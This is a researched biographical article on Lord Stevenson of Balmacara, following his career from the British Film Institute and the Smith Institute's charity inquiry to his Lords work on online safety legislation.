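# Wilf Stevenson, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara: career and public views, from the British Film Institute to digital policy in the House of Lords

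## The career in outline: what the official registers show

Wilf Stevenson, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara (Robert Wilfrid Stevenson, born 19 April 1947), is a Labour member of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. He worked in college administration in Edinburgh, directed the British Film Institute and then the Smith Institute, a social-democratic think tank, and advised Gordon Brown in Downing Street before entering the Lords in July 2010. For most of the next fourteen years he spoke for Labour on business, trade, culture and digital policy. Since Labour returned to government in July 2024, he has been a backbencher, speaking on online safety, copyright and artificial intelligence.

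UK Parliament's *Lord Stevenson of Balmacara*, an entry in its public register of members' careers, lists his main jobs from 1974 onwards. Published biographies add his education, his first job and a few smaller posts.

| Dates | Post or event |
|---|---|
| By 1970 | Edinburgh Academy, then chemistry at University College, Oxford |
| 1970–74 | Research officer, Edinburgh University Students' Association |
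| 1974–87 | Secretary and academic registrar, Napier College, Edinburgh |
| Date not given | Accountancy qualification (ACCA) at Napier |
| 1987–88 | Deputy director, British Film Institute |
| 1988–97 | Director, British Film Institute |
| 1997–2009 | Director, Smith Institute (to 2008 in some biographies) |
| 2008–10 | Governor, Prestwood Lodge School |
| 2009–10 | Senior policy adviser, 10 Downing Street (from 2008 in some biographies) |
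| July 2010 | Life peer; member of the House of Lords since then |
| 2010–14 | Governor and deputy chair, Chiltern Way Federation |
| 2011–15 | Chair, Foundation for Credit Counselling |
| 2010–24 | Opposition posts in the Lords, dated in full further down |

### Edinburgh, 1970–87

Strictly speaking, neither of the Edinburgh jobs was at a university. The students' association represents Edinburgh University's students but is separate from the university. Napier was then a college of commerce and technology, and became a university only in 1992, five years after Stevenson left. It is now Edinburgh Napier University, and it gave him an honorary doctorate in 2008.

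A college secretary is normally the senior administrator under the principal. The secretary prepares the governing body's business and looks after staffing, contracts and buildings, often with some responsibility for money. An academic registrar runs admissions, student records and examinations. Stevenson held both titles together, which suggests that he ran much of Napier's work outside the classroom, though the register doesn't list his duties. An accountancy qualification would have been useful in such a post.

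Stevenson became friends with Gordon Brown, the future prime minister, during his years at the students' association. They met in the early 1970s, when Brown was an undergraduate. By 1972 Brown was a postgraduate and had been elected Rector, who chairs the university's governing court. The University of Edinburgh's *Election of Gordon Brown as Rector, 1972* describes two campaigns on campus at the time, one to cut the university's financial ties with apartheid South Africa and the other to give students more say in how the university was run. As a research officer at the students' association, Stevenson would have worked close to both, though the registers don't show what part he took. The two men remained friends, and Stevenson later helped edit collections of Brown's speeches, published in 2006 and 2010, and joined his staff in Downing Street.

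### How the House of Lords works

The Lords revises bills and questions ministers, but it rarely tries to defeat the elected House of Commons. Most of its members are life peers, who hold a title and a seat that their children do not inherit. The monarch appoints them on the prime minister's advice. Stevenson's peerage dates from 13 July 2010. He entered the House on 15 July, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Stevenson of Balmacara*, a profile on an independent website that tracks politicians. The dates differ because a new peer receives the title before taking the seat.

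Some hereditary peers sat alongside the life peers until the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* ended their right to attend at the close of the parliamentary session, which the House of Lords Library dates to 29 April 2026. *Peerages and Membership of the House of Lords*, by the legal blogger ObiterJ (2026), quotes a House of Commons Library briefing that lists only life peers and the Lords Spiritual (Church of England bishops) as remaining members. The reform did not affect Stevenson's seat.

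Government ministers and the opposition's shadow spokespersons sit on the front benches. UK Parliament's *Backbench (backbenchers)* defines a backbencher as any member who holds neither role. A shadow spokesperson speaks for the opposition on one department's business, replying to the minister in debates and proposing the party's amendments. One person often covers several departments, as Stevenson did for years.

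A whip is a party officer who organises members' votes. In the Commons that is most of the job, but Lords whips have wider duties. The government's description of the post, *Lord in Waiting (Government Whip)*, gives them the same constitutional position as departmental ministers. They answer questions, respond to debates and take bills through the House, and where a department has no minister in the Lords, a whip handles all of its business there. The opposition has whips as well, as the Electoral Reform Society's *Are there whips in the House of Lords?* explains, and they also often speak for the party on bills, so a whip with no spokesperson's title may still be leading for Labour on a bill.

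UK Parliament's *Bill stages* lists five stages that every bill goes through in each House. First reading is a formality with no debate. At second reading, members debate the bill's general principles. They examine the text and propose amendments in committee, and do so again at report stage. At third reading, they decide whether to pass the bill.

Any member of the Lords can take part in a bill's committee stage, and the government cannot impose a deadline. The Hansard Society, writing about the assisted dying bill, notes that the stage ends only when the House has decided every clause and amendment. Some bills go to a Grand Committee, which meets in a separate room. According to UK Parliament, motions there must pass unanimously, so one objector can block an amendment.

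Members may vote on amendments when the whole House sits as a committee in the main chamber, but the Green peer Jenny Jones writes in *Stages of a Bill through the House* that they usually debate their amendments and withdraw them, then bring the most important ones back for a vote at report stage if they have enough support. The interval gives ministers time to offer concessions. Unlike the Commons, the Lords can also amend a bill at third reading, provided the House has not already fully considered and voted on the issue. Governments use this stage to keep earlier promises, according to UK Parliament's *Third reading (Lords)*. An opposition member can therefore get a law changed without winning a vote, so the number of divisions won is a poor measure of what a spokesperson achieved.

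If the two Houses pass different versions of a bill, they send it back and forth until they agree, a process known as ping-pong. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary ping pong* lists the options. The House that receives an amendment can accept it, change it, reject it with a reason, or reject it and offer a substitute (an "amendment in lieu"). The other House can then give way, make a counter-offer or insist on its original wording. If one House insists on an amendment and the other insists on rejecting it, the whole bill falls, as the European Parliamentary Elections Bill did in 1997–98.

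That outcome is rare. The Lords usually sees its role as asking the Commons to think again, and multiple rounds are uncommon. The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 underpin this by letting a government pass a blocked bill in the following session. Ministers generally prefer to compromise rather than wait, so the prospect of delay gives the Lords most of its bargaining power. Ping-pong does not apply to money bills such as the annual Finance Bill, which the Lords cannot amend.

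### Labour posts, 2010–24

UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists ten opposition posts for Stevenson. All but one are as a shadow spokesperson.

| Post | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Culture, Media and Sport | 13 October 2010 | 21 June 2017 |
| Business, Innovation and Skills | 5 September 2011 | 14 July 2016 |
| Opposition whip | 17 October 2011 | 28 January 2021 |
| Education | 1 July 2016 | 21 June 2017 |
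| Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | 14 July 2016 | 21 June 2017 |
| International Trade | 1 May 2019 | 14 April 2020 |
| Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and International Trade | 15 April 2020 | 28 January 2021 |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | 14 May 2020 | 28 January 2021 |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | 10 October 2022 | 20 February 2023 |
| Science, Innovation and Technology | 21 February 2023 | 5 July 2024 |

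Stevenson's ten titles overstate how often he changed roles, because some of the changes follow the government's reorganisation of its departments. His business brief was renamed on 14 July 2016, when one department replaced another. His digital brief moved to a new science department in February 2023, with one entry ending the day before the next begins.

The 22 months from June 2017 to May 2019 are harder to interpret because the register lists no spokesperson's post for Stevenson, though he was still a whip and seems to have continued his front-bench work. In March 2026 he told the Lords that he had led the opposition front bench on the Trade Bill, in debates "which lasted over three years". The speech is in *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record. The Trade Act became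 law in April 2021, so three years of debate would reach back to spring 2018, when he had no spokesperson's post. This is Stevenson's own recollection five years later, but it fits the way whips work in the Lords. The simplest explanation is that he led on the bill as a whip until he received the trade title in 2019.

Stevenson gave up all three of his posts, including opposition whip, on 28 January 2021. Biographies that describe him as an opposition whip "since 2011" are out of date. He returned to the front bench in October 2022 and stayed until 5 July 2024, the day after the general election that Labour won. The register lists no government post for him after that.

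### Committees, 2010–26

Backbenchers do much of their work in select committees, which take evidence and publish reports. The dates below combine the members' register with a second UK Parliament database, whose entry is also titled *Lord Stevenson of Balmacara*.

| Committee | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Communications and Digital | 15 November 2010 | 21 January 2011 |
| Intellectual Property (Unjustified Threats) Bill | 13 September 2016 | 9 November 2016 |
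| Communications and Digital | 28 January 2021 | 19 January 2022 |
| Draft Online Safety Bill (joint with the Commons) | 22 July 2021 | 30 May 2024 |
| Finance Bill Sub-Committee | 5 September 2023 | 30 May 2024 |
| International Agreements | 30 January 2025 | No end date listed |
| Home-based Working | 30 January 2025 | 27 October 2025 |
| Numeracy for Life | 27 January 2026 | No end date listed |

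The register's end dates can be misleading. It lists Stevenson as a member of the joint committee on the draft Online Safety Bill until 30 May 2024, the day Parliament dissolved for the election, but the committee published its report in December 2021. The entry is therefore not evidence of nearly three years' work.

The two databases also differ on whether Stevenson's membership of the Home-based Working Committee has ended. One gives no end date, and the other gives 27 October 2025. The end date is almost certainly right, because TheyWorkForYou gives the same dates for another member, which suggests that the committee itself ended that day.

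It is less clear whether Stevenson is still a member of the International Agreements Committee, which examines treaties. The House appointed him to it on 30 January 2025, and the database has no end date. In the March 2026 debate, he called himself "a recent member of it". After fourteen months on the committee, that suggests he had just left, but it could also mean he was still a fairly new member, and he spoke of "our report".

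His most recent appointment listed by UK Parliament in September 2026, when he was still a member, was to the Numeracy for Life Committee, which the House set up to consider numeracy in England. In *Numeracy for Life*, the committee's chair, Lord Agnew, promised a final report in November 2026. Special inquiry committees normally end once they have reported, so his membership should end soon.

### What the entries leave out

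UK Parliament lists 959 recorded votes for Stevenson, but warns that no procedure exists for recording a deliberate abstention. A missing vote may therefore mean that he was ill, busy in a committee room, or abstaining. His listed policy interests include intellectual property, science and technology, education, and bees. The list does not name online safety or artificial intelligence, although he has spoken on both.

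The register also doesn't record why Stevenson left any post. He joined the Communications and Digital Committee in January 2021, on the day his front-bench posts ended. This looks like a planned move, but a reshuffle could have produced the same dates. The blank after July 2024, when Labour took office, is also unexplained. He was 77 by then, and he may have been passed over for a ministerial job or may not have wanted one. The register shows when he had the job of speaking for Labour, but his influence can be judged only from the bills and debates, which can show whether ministers made any concessions.

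## The British Film Institute, the Smith Institute and Downing Street, 1988–2010

Stevenson joined the British Film Institute (BFI) as deputy director in 1987 and became director the following year. The BFI dates from 1933, when its government grant was £4,500. Geoffrey Nowell-Smith, who headed its education and publishing departments and later co-edited a history of it, describes its work in a set of essays that opens with Toby Miller's *Who Are These People?* (2008). By the end of the 1970s, he writes, the BFI preserved films, showed them at its own National Film Theatre on London's South Bank, ran the London Film Festival, kept a world-renowned library, published books, supported cinemas around the country and produced feature films. According to Nowell-Smith, organisations in other countries did some of these things, but none did so many.

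The BFI depended on government money, which was uneven. After years of thin funding, its grant nearly tripled between 1965 and 1969. Anthony Smith, director from 1979 to 1988, then found private donors on a scale the institute had not known before. Richard Paterson, a former BFI head of research, and the BFI itself write in *In memory of Anthony Smith CBE* that Smith raised millions of pounds for the Museum of the Moving Image, which opened on the South Bank in 1988. Smith also cultivated the philanthropist John Paul Getty Jr, whose gifts paid for the BFI's headquarters in Stephen Street and a conservation centre for the film archive at Berkhamsted, north-west of London. The museum drew nearly half a million visitors a year at no cost to the taxpayer, and Nowell-Smith thinks this won over even committed Thatcherites.

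Stevenson took over an institution with new buildings and a high reputation. But the conservation centre still needed staff, and the departments had long fought over money. Ian Christie, who worked at the BFI for twenty years, describes these rivalries in the BFI's *Leslie Hardcastle obituary*. The National Film Theatre wanted more prints to screen, while the archive put preservation first. Christie presents the museum as a rare case in which the BFI's "often warring personalities" agreed to work together, and he credits Smith's leadership for this.

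### The film archive and Clyde Jeavons's account

The most detailed recollections of Stevenson as director come from an opponent, Clyde Jeavons, who ran the National Film Archive from about 1990 until 1997. In an oral history recorded in 2016 and 2017, the British Entertainment History Project's *Clyde Jeavons*, he says that Smith recommended Stevenson as his successor ahead of two fully qualified candidates, Christopher Frayling and Colin Ford, and later regretted it. In Jeavons's view, Stevenson had been a good deputy but could not make the step up to director. He remembers Stevenson as charming and persuasive in private but "stormy" and sometimes outrageous on committees.

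Jeavons's account of Smith's regret is hearsay, though Smith was still alive when Jeavons gave it on the record. Jeavons also had reasons to be grateful to Stevenson and to resent him. He believes he got the curator's job partly because Stevenson wanted him to have it, and lost it because Stevenson wanted him out.

Their quarrel was mostly about control. Stevenson's BFI had a new layer of management between the director and the heads of department, who no longer controlled their own budgets. Jeavons says that BFI management took up so much of his time that his deputy, Anne Fleming, was virtually running the archive day to day. His predecessor, David Francis, had already resigned, fed up with the new management style and the loss of his independence as curator. The two curators seem to have had the same complaint, although Jeavons is the source for both accounts.

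The worst disputes were over money for nitrate film, an early stock that burns easily and decays, so archives have to copy it before the images are lost. Jeavons had secured a special fund for this work and says that Stevenson and a deputy director, Michael Prescott, kept taking money from it, which he calls stealing. A director trying to balance a budget across a dozen activities might have seen it as setting priorities, and Jeavons gives no figures that would help readers judge between the two views.

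Jeavons says that Stevenson brought in outside reviewers hoping to shrink the archive. Its staff befriended the man conducting the review and persuaded him that they were badly short-handed. He recommended roughly quadrupling their numbers, and Stevenson had to carry this out. For two or three years Berkhamsted was a fully staffed film laboratory, with a repair team of about twenty. Jeavons is guessing at Stevenson's motive, but he was well placed to know the size of his own staff, and by his account the archive grew substantially under Stevenson. After Jeavons left, the BFI reduced the centre to what he calls a skeleton staff.

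The BFI also sought money from the National Lottery, which began in 1994 and set aside part of its income for the arts and heritage. Jeavons says the archive's bid succeeded and credits Fleming, who prepared it while he was busy with management. The Lottery money is therefore hard to treat as Stevenson's personal achievement, though the BFI sought it under his direction.

Jeavons left the curatorship in 1997, the same year Stevenson's directorship ended. According to the project's summary of the interview, "the BFI Director" and a financial sub-committee manoeuvred him out. In the interview itself, Jeavons names Stevenson and says the two had "fought one battle too many". He adds that Stevenson left later, when Jeavons was already working for the BFI as a consultant. That order fits the published dates, so the director was almost certainly Stevenson and not a successor. Jeavons admits that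 he could have fought to stay. The BFI kept him on, at what he considered decent pay, to organise an international congress of film archives in 2000.

### The plans of 1996

In March 1996 the BFI published BFI 2000, a reassessment of its work. Tes' *Film institute to focus on research* (1996) reported that the reassessment began with a need to save money. The 40-strong education department would lose twelve jobs and gain six new ones. It would run fewer events and training sessions, and concentrate on research and teaching materials. Colin MacCabe, who headed the department, presented the changes as a way to raise standards while media studies courses multiplied.

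The building plans were much more ambitious, and most of them came to nothing.

| Proposal in March 1996 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Extend the Museum of the Moving Image into the National Film Theatre's site | The museum closed in 1999 |
| Build London's first large-screen IMAX cinema on disused land near Waterloo | The BFI had an IMAX cinema by 2008 |
| Move the National Film Theatre to a new national cinema centre in the West End | It stayed on the South Bank and is now called BFI Southbank |
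| Set up an "Imagination Network" of multimedia centres around the country, if the Lottery would pay | Miller's 2008 list of BFI services includes no such network |

The proposals depended on one another. The museum could not expand into the National Film Theatre's site until the theatre moved, and in March 1996 the BFI had neither a confirmed new site for the theatre nor a date for the move. The IMAX needed only a vacant plot, which may be why it survived.

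Stevenson had left by the time the museum closed and was not responsible for the decision. Jeavons says that Joan Bakewell, then the BFI's chair, agreed to the closure under pressure from the governors, and he thinks the reason was financial. The BFI had proposed to enlarge the museum only three years before closing it, so it is unclear how secure its finances were when Stevenson drew up the plans.

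Nowell-Smith says the BFI gradually lost writers and scholars in the early 1990s, when Stevenson was director, but doesn't blame him for it. He thinks the BFI was bound to lose its central place in film culture, partly because universities had taken up the subject its staff had pioneered. He thinks the decisive change came after Stevenson left, when the Labour government elected in 1997 put the BFI under a new film council that took over its film production and regional distribution.

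### The Smith Institute and the law on charities

Stevenson next worked at the Smith Institute, a much smaller organisation with much closer links to government. It was set up in 1997 in memory of John Smith, the Labour leader who died in 1994, and was a registered charity whose purpose was to educate the public about the UK economy. *The Smith Institute*, an entry on Powerbase, a website that monitors lobbying, quotes the institute as saying that it looked for the most recent research on a topic and presented it at seminars attended by ministers, backbenchers, advisers, civil servants and people from business.

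The institute held more than 150 events at 11 Downing Street, the chancellor's official residence, during Gordon Brown's ten years as chancellor, an average of more than one a month, according to the BBC's *No evidence of think-tank PM link*. In December 2004 the Treasury minister John Healey, standing in for Brown, reminded guests that Stevenson sent a letter before each seminar explaining that they were there by kind permission of the chancellor. Guido, a political blog hostile to the institute, quoted the remarks, but Healey was friendly to the institute and was giving a routine welcome.

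The institute had other links to Brown besides the venue and his friendship with Stevenson. Ed Balls joined it as a senior research fellow in 2004, after resigning as Brown's economic adviser, and became a Labour MP the following year.

None of this was unlawful in itself. In *Charities and Restrictions on Political Activities*, Alison Dunn (2008) explains that an organisation in England and Wales must have wholly charitable purposes to qualify as a charity, and that the law does not count a political aim as charitable. A charity may campaign to change the law or government policy, but only as a means to its charitable purpose. Dunn finds this part of the law vague because the courts decide case by case how much campaigning is too much. Governments have defended the restriction by arguing that, because charities receive tax relief, taxpayers and donors should not have to support political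 causes they may not share.

The rule on party politics is stricter, and bars a charity from supporting any political party. The Charity Commission's *Charities Back on Track*, a review of the regulator's cases in 2008–09, says that a charity may back a policy if this serves its own purposes, but may not champion one party or try to discredit another. This is awkward for a think tank, whose seminars are more useful if politicians attend. Politicians tend to make party political remarks, and the charity must make sure these remarks don't come to define its work.

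### The complaint and the inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had discussed similar concerns with the Smith Institute in 2001 and advised it to safeguard its independence. The institute therefore had several years' notice of the problem before newspapers raised it again in late 2006.

The Conservative complaint was mainly about a seminar held that year. Andrew Grice (2007) reported in *Charity to be investigated over 'Gordon Brown links'* that the speaker was Bob Shrum, a former campaign strategist for the US Democrats. Shrum reportedly compared David Cameron's relaunch of the Conservative Party to George Bush's 2000 presidential campaign, and argued that Labour should brand Cameron an "empty opportunist". A company wholly owned by the institute had organised the event. Chris Grayling, a member of the shadow cabinet, wrote to the Commission to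 question whether the institute should be a charity.

The Commission opened a statutory inquiry, which Grice reported on 2 February 2007. Statutory inquiries are the more serious of the Commission's two kinds of investigation, and made up only 19 of the 168 cases it opened in 2008–09. The Commission set out to establish whether the institute was really operating as an educational charity and whether it had engaged in improper political activity. The institute welcomed the inquiry, said it had co-operated since receiving a letter from the Commission on 1 December 2006, and described its trustees as "vigilant" in following the Commission's guidelines.

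### What the Commission found

The government's list of *Archived inquiry reports* (2015) dates the Commission's report to 18 July 2008. The Commission first confirmed that the Smith Institute was a charity and that its work had educational value and was something the public could use freely. The BBC reported that the Commission also found most of the institute's output was not party political.

The Commission's main criticism was that the institute's work was not always "sufficiently balanced and neutral", as charity law requires. It pointed to party political remarks that Shrum and the former foreign secretary Margaret Beckett made at events. It also objected that an invitation to a January 2007 event was itself a party political statement. The invitation is harder to excuse than the speeches, because a charity has more control over its invitations than over what its guests say. The Commission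 concluded that the remarks, together with the predominance of Labour politicians in the institute's activities, had compromised the charity's independence.

The Commission found that repeated use of 11 Downing Street might have linked the institute with Labour and the government in the public mind. The trustees had regarded the house as part of the national fabric and not really party political, but they now promised to use it less. An early version of the BBC story included the Commission's phrase "concerns remain" about the venue, which the BBC dropped from its next version 41 minutes later. The BBC kept a fuller quotation with much the same meaning. The Commission objected to how the arrangement looked and did not say that holding a seminar there was improper in itself.

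The Commission accepted that hiring Balls had been a "reasonable decision". It found no evidence that Brown had been involved in using the institute to further his political aspirations, though it could understand why people had thought so. This finding covers only Brown's own conduct and is compatible with the criticism that the institute's events leaned towards his party.

The Charity Commission also found that the trustees, who are legally responsible for the charity, were not engaged enough to supervise the institute properly and did not adequately manage the risks to its independence and reputation. It used its legal powers to order them to put new systems in place. They had to begin a governance review and report back in six months, and the Commission planned to visit a year later. The Commission said the case did not involve a charity giving money to a political party.

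The Commission's summary does not mention the director and makes no finding of personal misconduct against him. A charity's director normally works for the trustees and runs the organisation from day to day, so criticism of the board for weak supervision also raises questions about how the staff were working. Stevenson had been in charge of those staff since 1997, and his letters went to the seminar guests. It is reasonable to infer from his job that he shared responsibility for the choice of speakers and venue.

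### Reactions and departure

The Guardian's *Thinktank linked to Gordon Brown breached charity laws* (2008) reported that the institute had broken the law by getting involved in party politics, while the BBC's report on the same inquiry led with the lack of evidence against Brown. Both had support in the findings, though the Guardian's wording is a little stronger than that of the Commission, which said in its summary that poor management had left the institute "vulnerable to the perception" of involvement in party politics.

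The institute welcomed the report but did not accept that every remark at its events had to be politically neutral. This is sensible as a general point, since a seminar where politicians could say nothing partisan would be very dull, but it addresses only part of the criticism. The Commission had objected to the remarks in combination with a guest list dominated by one party. A wider range of speakers would have met much of that objection without restricting what anyone said.

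The Conservatives took the report as proof of their suspicions. Greg Clark, their charities spokesman, said that the institute was "umbilically linked" to Brown and Labour, according to the Politics.co.uk news article *Brown-friendly charity attacked over its independence*. He was shocked that Brown had not answered the Commission's letters. Theresa Villiers, another Conservative frontbencher, used freedom of information law to ask the Treasury for details of Brown's links with the institute.

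Ministry of Truth, a blog sympathetic to the institute, quotes the inquiry report as saying that the Commission contacted Brown and Balls to offer them a chance to comment on its findings. If these were the letters Clark complained about, Brown had declined a right of reply, which is less serious than refusing to give evidence. The blog also quotes a paragraph about a complainant, whom it identifies as the author of Guido. The Commission ordered this person to produce the further evidence they claimed to have, and received nothing that was not already public.

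Ministry of Truth also argued that the criticisms could apply equally to Policy Exchange, another charity and a think tank close to Cameron. It contrasted both with the Centre for Policy Studies, which had chosen not to take charitable status so that it could pursue political aims freely. The source is partisan and was defending its own side, but the comparison helps explain part of the Smith Institute's trouble. The institute tried to combine the tax advantages of a charity with the political connections of a party's favourite think tank. It is harder to blame the legal structure alone, because the trustees had been warned of the risk in 2001 and could have acted on it.

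Within about a month, the institute had lost both its chairman and its director. Richard Reeves (2008), in *Will the internet kill thinktanks?*, mentioned the departures on 20 August, straight after describing the Commission's criticism. The timing suggests a connection, though Stevenson may already have been planning to move to Downing Street. The parliamentary register lists him at the Smith Institute until 2009, but the biographies that give 2008 fit better with Reeves's article.

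### Downing Street and the edited speeches

Stevenson then became a senior policy adviser at 10 Downing Street under Brown, who had been prime minister since June 2007. Some biographies date the post from 2008, which is plausible if he left the institute that summer. The register's date of 2009 is also possible if there was a gap between the two jobs. His title doesn't show which policies he worked on, so it is not evidence that he was responsible for particular decisions of Brown's government.

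Stevenson also edited two collections of Brown's speeches. *Moving Britain Forward*, published in 2006, covers Brown's years as chancellor, and *The Change We Choose*, published in 2010, covers the early part of his premiership. The first volume appeared while Stevenson was still running the Smith Institute, in the same year as the Shrum seminar. Charity law restricts what a charity does but leaves its employees free to hold political views and pursue their own political projects, so the book was not in itself a breach. But it cannot have helped the institute's efforts to persuade people of its distance from the chancellor. By the time the second volume appeared, Stevenson no longer had to appear neutral.

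## Labour's front bench in the Lords, 2010–2024: the record of bills and amendments

Labour was in opposition throughout Stevenson's years on the front bench, so he could change a bill only by persuading ministers or outvoting them. To win a vote, he needed allies in other parties or among the crossbenchers, who belong to no party. Most of the changes he can claim came through negotiation.

### The press, the BBC and personal data

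Some of his early work had little lasting effect. Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which followed the Leveson inquiry into press conduct, would have made many newspapers outside a recognised regulator pay both sides' legal costs, even in cases they won. Ministers never brought it into force, and the Media Act 2024 repealed it.

Stevenson told peers in February 2024 that he slightly regretted the repeal because his name had been on the original amendment. In that speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *141 Lord Stevenson of Balmacara debates involving the Department for Digital, Culture*, he said he thought the amendment had gone into a higher education bill he was handling. That must be a slip, since the higher education bill came three years later. He may have been thinking of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, a business measure to which peers added a related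 clause protecting the royal charter on press regulation.

His business brief overlapped with his years as chair of the Foundation for Credit Counselling, the charity behind StepChange, which gives free advice to people in debt. The role probably taught him a lot about how lenders treat their customers, but it is not evidence that the charity shaped any particular amendment.

He drew on his charity work more openly as a backbencher in July 2021, in a debate on the Charities Bill (in the same collection as Parallel Parliament's *Freedom of Speech*, 2021). Thirteen years after the Charity Commission's inquiry into the Smith Institute, he described the Commission as a relatively weak regulator with too much work and too little money. He also wanted Parliament to keep open the question of paying trustees, which an American charity he was involved with did.

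Stevenson was culture spokesperson when the Digital Economy Bill went through Parliament in 2016–17. The government rejected a proposal for an independent assessment of how much money the BBC needed, and he was still asking for one in July 2020. The act required pornography sites to check users' ages, but ministers abandoned that scheme in 2019 without enforcing it. Later online safety legislation addressed the same problem.

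In a September 2017 speech, available on Parallel Parliament, Stevenson said he hoped the coming Data Protection Bill would let people have online material deleted, refuse consent to the use of their data, and contest decisions that algorithms made about them. His only listed post at the time was opposition whip. The EU's data protection regulation, due to apply in Britain from May 2018, already contained versions of all three rights, so their arrival in British law is little evidence of his influence.

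### A concession on broadband, and a ban on foreign owners

The Telecommunications Infrastructure (Leasehold Property) Bill, a minor bill in 2020, is a better example of what he could obtain. It made it easier for telecoms companies to install equipment in blocks of flats whose landlords did not reply to them. Stevenson, who had held the digital brief for six weeks, proposed that a company using this right should, where practicable, choose equipment that would let residents switch providers later.

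Stevenson had raised the idea in committee, received a friendly answer and thought the matter closed. After talking to officials and the minister, Baroness Barran, he thought he could get more, so he brought it back at report stage on 29 June. Parallel Parliament records that Barran insisted the bill already prevented lock-in but offered to make this explicit at third reading. Stevenson said he was "extremely content" and withdrew his amendment. The government conceded little, since Barran thought the bill already had this effect. Liberal Democrat and Conservative peers had also spoken for the idea.

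In 2024 he worked with Baroness Stowell, the Conservative chair of the Communications and Digital Committee, on an amendment to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill about foreign states' ownership of British newspapers. The Telegraph was up for sale at the time. Stevenson later described the result as an absolute block on further foreign ownership, and in a debate on 1 May he thanked Stowell for her part in it.

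His role by then is not entirely clear. The parliamentary register lists him as science spokesperson until July 2024, but in the February debate on the Media Bill he said he was "freed from my responsibilities on the Front Bench". The bill belonged to the culture department, and Lord Bassam appears to have led on it for Labour, so Stevenson may have meant only that he was not in charge of that bill.

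### From the draft bill to the offer of February 2023

Stevenson was interested in online safety long before the government introduced its bill. In December 2013 he spoke on an earlier Online Safety Bill, a private member's bill from the crossbencher Baroness Howe, as Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill [HL] Debate* (2013) shows. In 2017 he said that Britain should aim to be the safest place for people to go online. The government adopted much the same slogan, and by 2023 he was calling it "slightly ridiculous shorthand".

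Stevenson was a member of the joint committee on the government's draft bill. The committee agreed its report on the morning of 10 December 2021, and he spoke in the Lords later that day. He could not reveal the report's contents, but said that in his own view social media companies had escaped responsibility for the design of their services for far too long. He argued that they wanted above all to keep people online, and that this could favour false or extreme content over accurate, considered content.

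By the time the Online Safety Bill reached the Lords in January 2023, the government had removed its duties on "legal but harmful" content for adults. Stevenson came to think that this was the right decision, probably taken for the wrong reasons. He wanted the law to regulate the systems that deliver content, and saw no good way for it to judge the content itself.

Labour had brought Stevenson back to the front bench to see the Online Safety Bill through. At second reading on 1 February 2023, calling himself an "acting Front-Bencher", he abandoned his prepared speech and proposed that the parties identify the changes they agreed on, keep votes to a minimum and have the bill in shape by report stage. He said he could think of no issue that Labour would push to ping-pong (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Bill Debate*, 2023).

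In June 2025, during a debate on another bill, Stevenson recalled telling the House that he did not want to work in opposition to the government on this one. He said he had spoken unscripted and feared being shot down (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*). His recollection is accurate in substance, but he had thought about the offer beforehand. In 2023 he told peers that he had missed part of the debate while working on the offer.

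Stevenson had been less accommodating two days before the offer. *Regime change* (Stevenson, 2023) called for action on online fraud, an ombudsman and measures against misinformation. He wrote that the next Labour government would bring forward its own changes if ministers resisted sensible ones. In the chamber he left out the threat and said only that there were "one or two quite sensible compromises" to make.

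### How the purposes clause changed

Stevenson opened the committee stage with Amendment 1 on 19 April 2023 (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford and Bishop of Leeds support statements of purpose*, 2023). The amendment listed seven purposes for the act and required the Secretary of State and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to have regard to them. The crossbencher Baroness Kidron, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the Conservative Lord Gilbert also signed it. All four had sat on the joint committee, which had recommended something similar.

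Stevenson argued, in remarks published in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*, that ministers had revised the bill so often that few people could follow it, and that a short statement at the start would help companies and the public. He particularly wanted a reference to reasonably foreseeable harm, because a regulator working from a list of known dangers might miss new ones. He gave the sudden growth of AI products as an example.

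The minister, Lord Parkinson, agreed with most of the aims but refused the amendment. He feared that new terms would create legal uncertainty and invite court challenges, and he did not accept public health as a main objective of the bill. He added that the joint committee had proposed these objectives for Ofcom, and that the bill already gave Ofcom its own objectives. Stevenson replied that Parkinson had just read out an excellent summary of the bill's aims, which would fit quite well into the bill with some editing.

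By July the government had drafted an opening clause that did much of this. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* lists the clause among the report-stage amendments, under the names of Parkinson and Stevenson.

| Stevenson's amendment, April 2023 | The agreed clause, July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Services comply with UK law and do not endanger public health or national security | Providers manage risks from illegal content and activity; public health and national security are gone |
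| More protection for children than for adults | Kept |
| Identify and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harm from the design and operation of services | Identify, mitigate and manage risks of harm from illegal content and activity, and from content and activity harmful to children |
| Respond to the disproportionate harm suffered by people with protected characteristics | Included, as risks that particularly affect people "with a certain characteristic" |
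| Services are safe by design | Kept |
| Safeguard freedom of expression and privacy | Kept, as users' rights |
| Transparency and accountability | Kept |
| Ministers and Ofcom must have regard to the purposes | Dropped |

The clause kept most of his headings but dropped the duty to have regard to them. At report stage he acknowledged that it lacked the legal effect a Conservative colleague wanted. This may not have troubled him much, since he had described his own version as declaratory in April. The change to the third purpose mattered more, because the new wording tied harm to content and activity, and peers were soon arguing about harm that came from design alone.

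Labour also wanted the clause to recognise people who face abuse because of a combination of characteristics, such as being both female and Jewish. The government responded with an amendment elsewhere in the bill. Stevenson accepted it on 17 July but thought it slightly missed the point, because his concern was how the characteristics combined rather than whether a person had more than one. The opening clause is now section 1 of the Online Safety Act.

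### What else the government conceded and refused

Stevenson and his allies had mixed results on the rest of the bill. Parallel Parliament covers the debate on content harmful to children. UK Parliament's list of committee amendments includes his on ministers' power to direct Ofcom, and its later list for the report stage includes the government's replacement.

| Issue | What Stevenson or his allies wanted | What the government did |
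|---|---|---|
| Content harmful to children | List the main kinds in the bill itself | Agreed, with a power for ministers to amend the list |
| Users' complaints | An ombudsman | Told Ofcom to report within two years, after which ministers may make the largest services offer independent dispute resolution |
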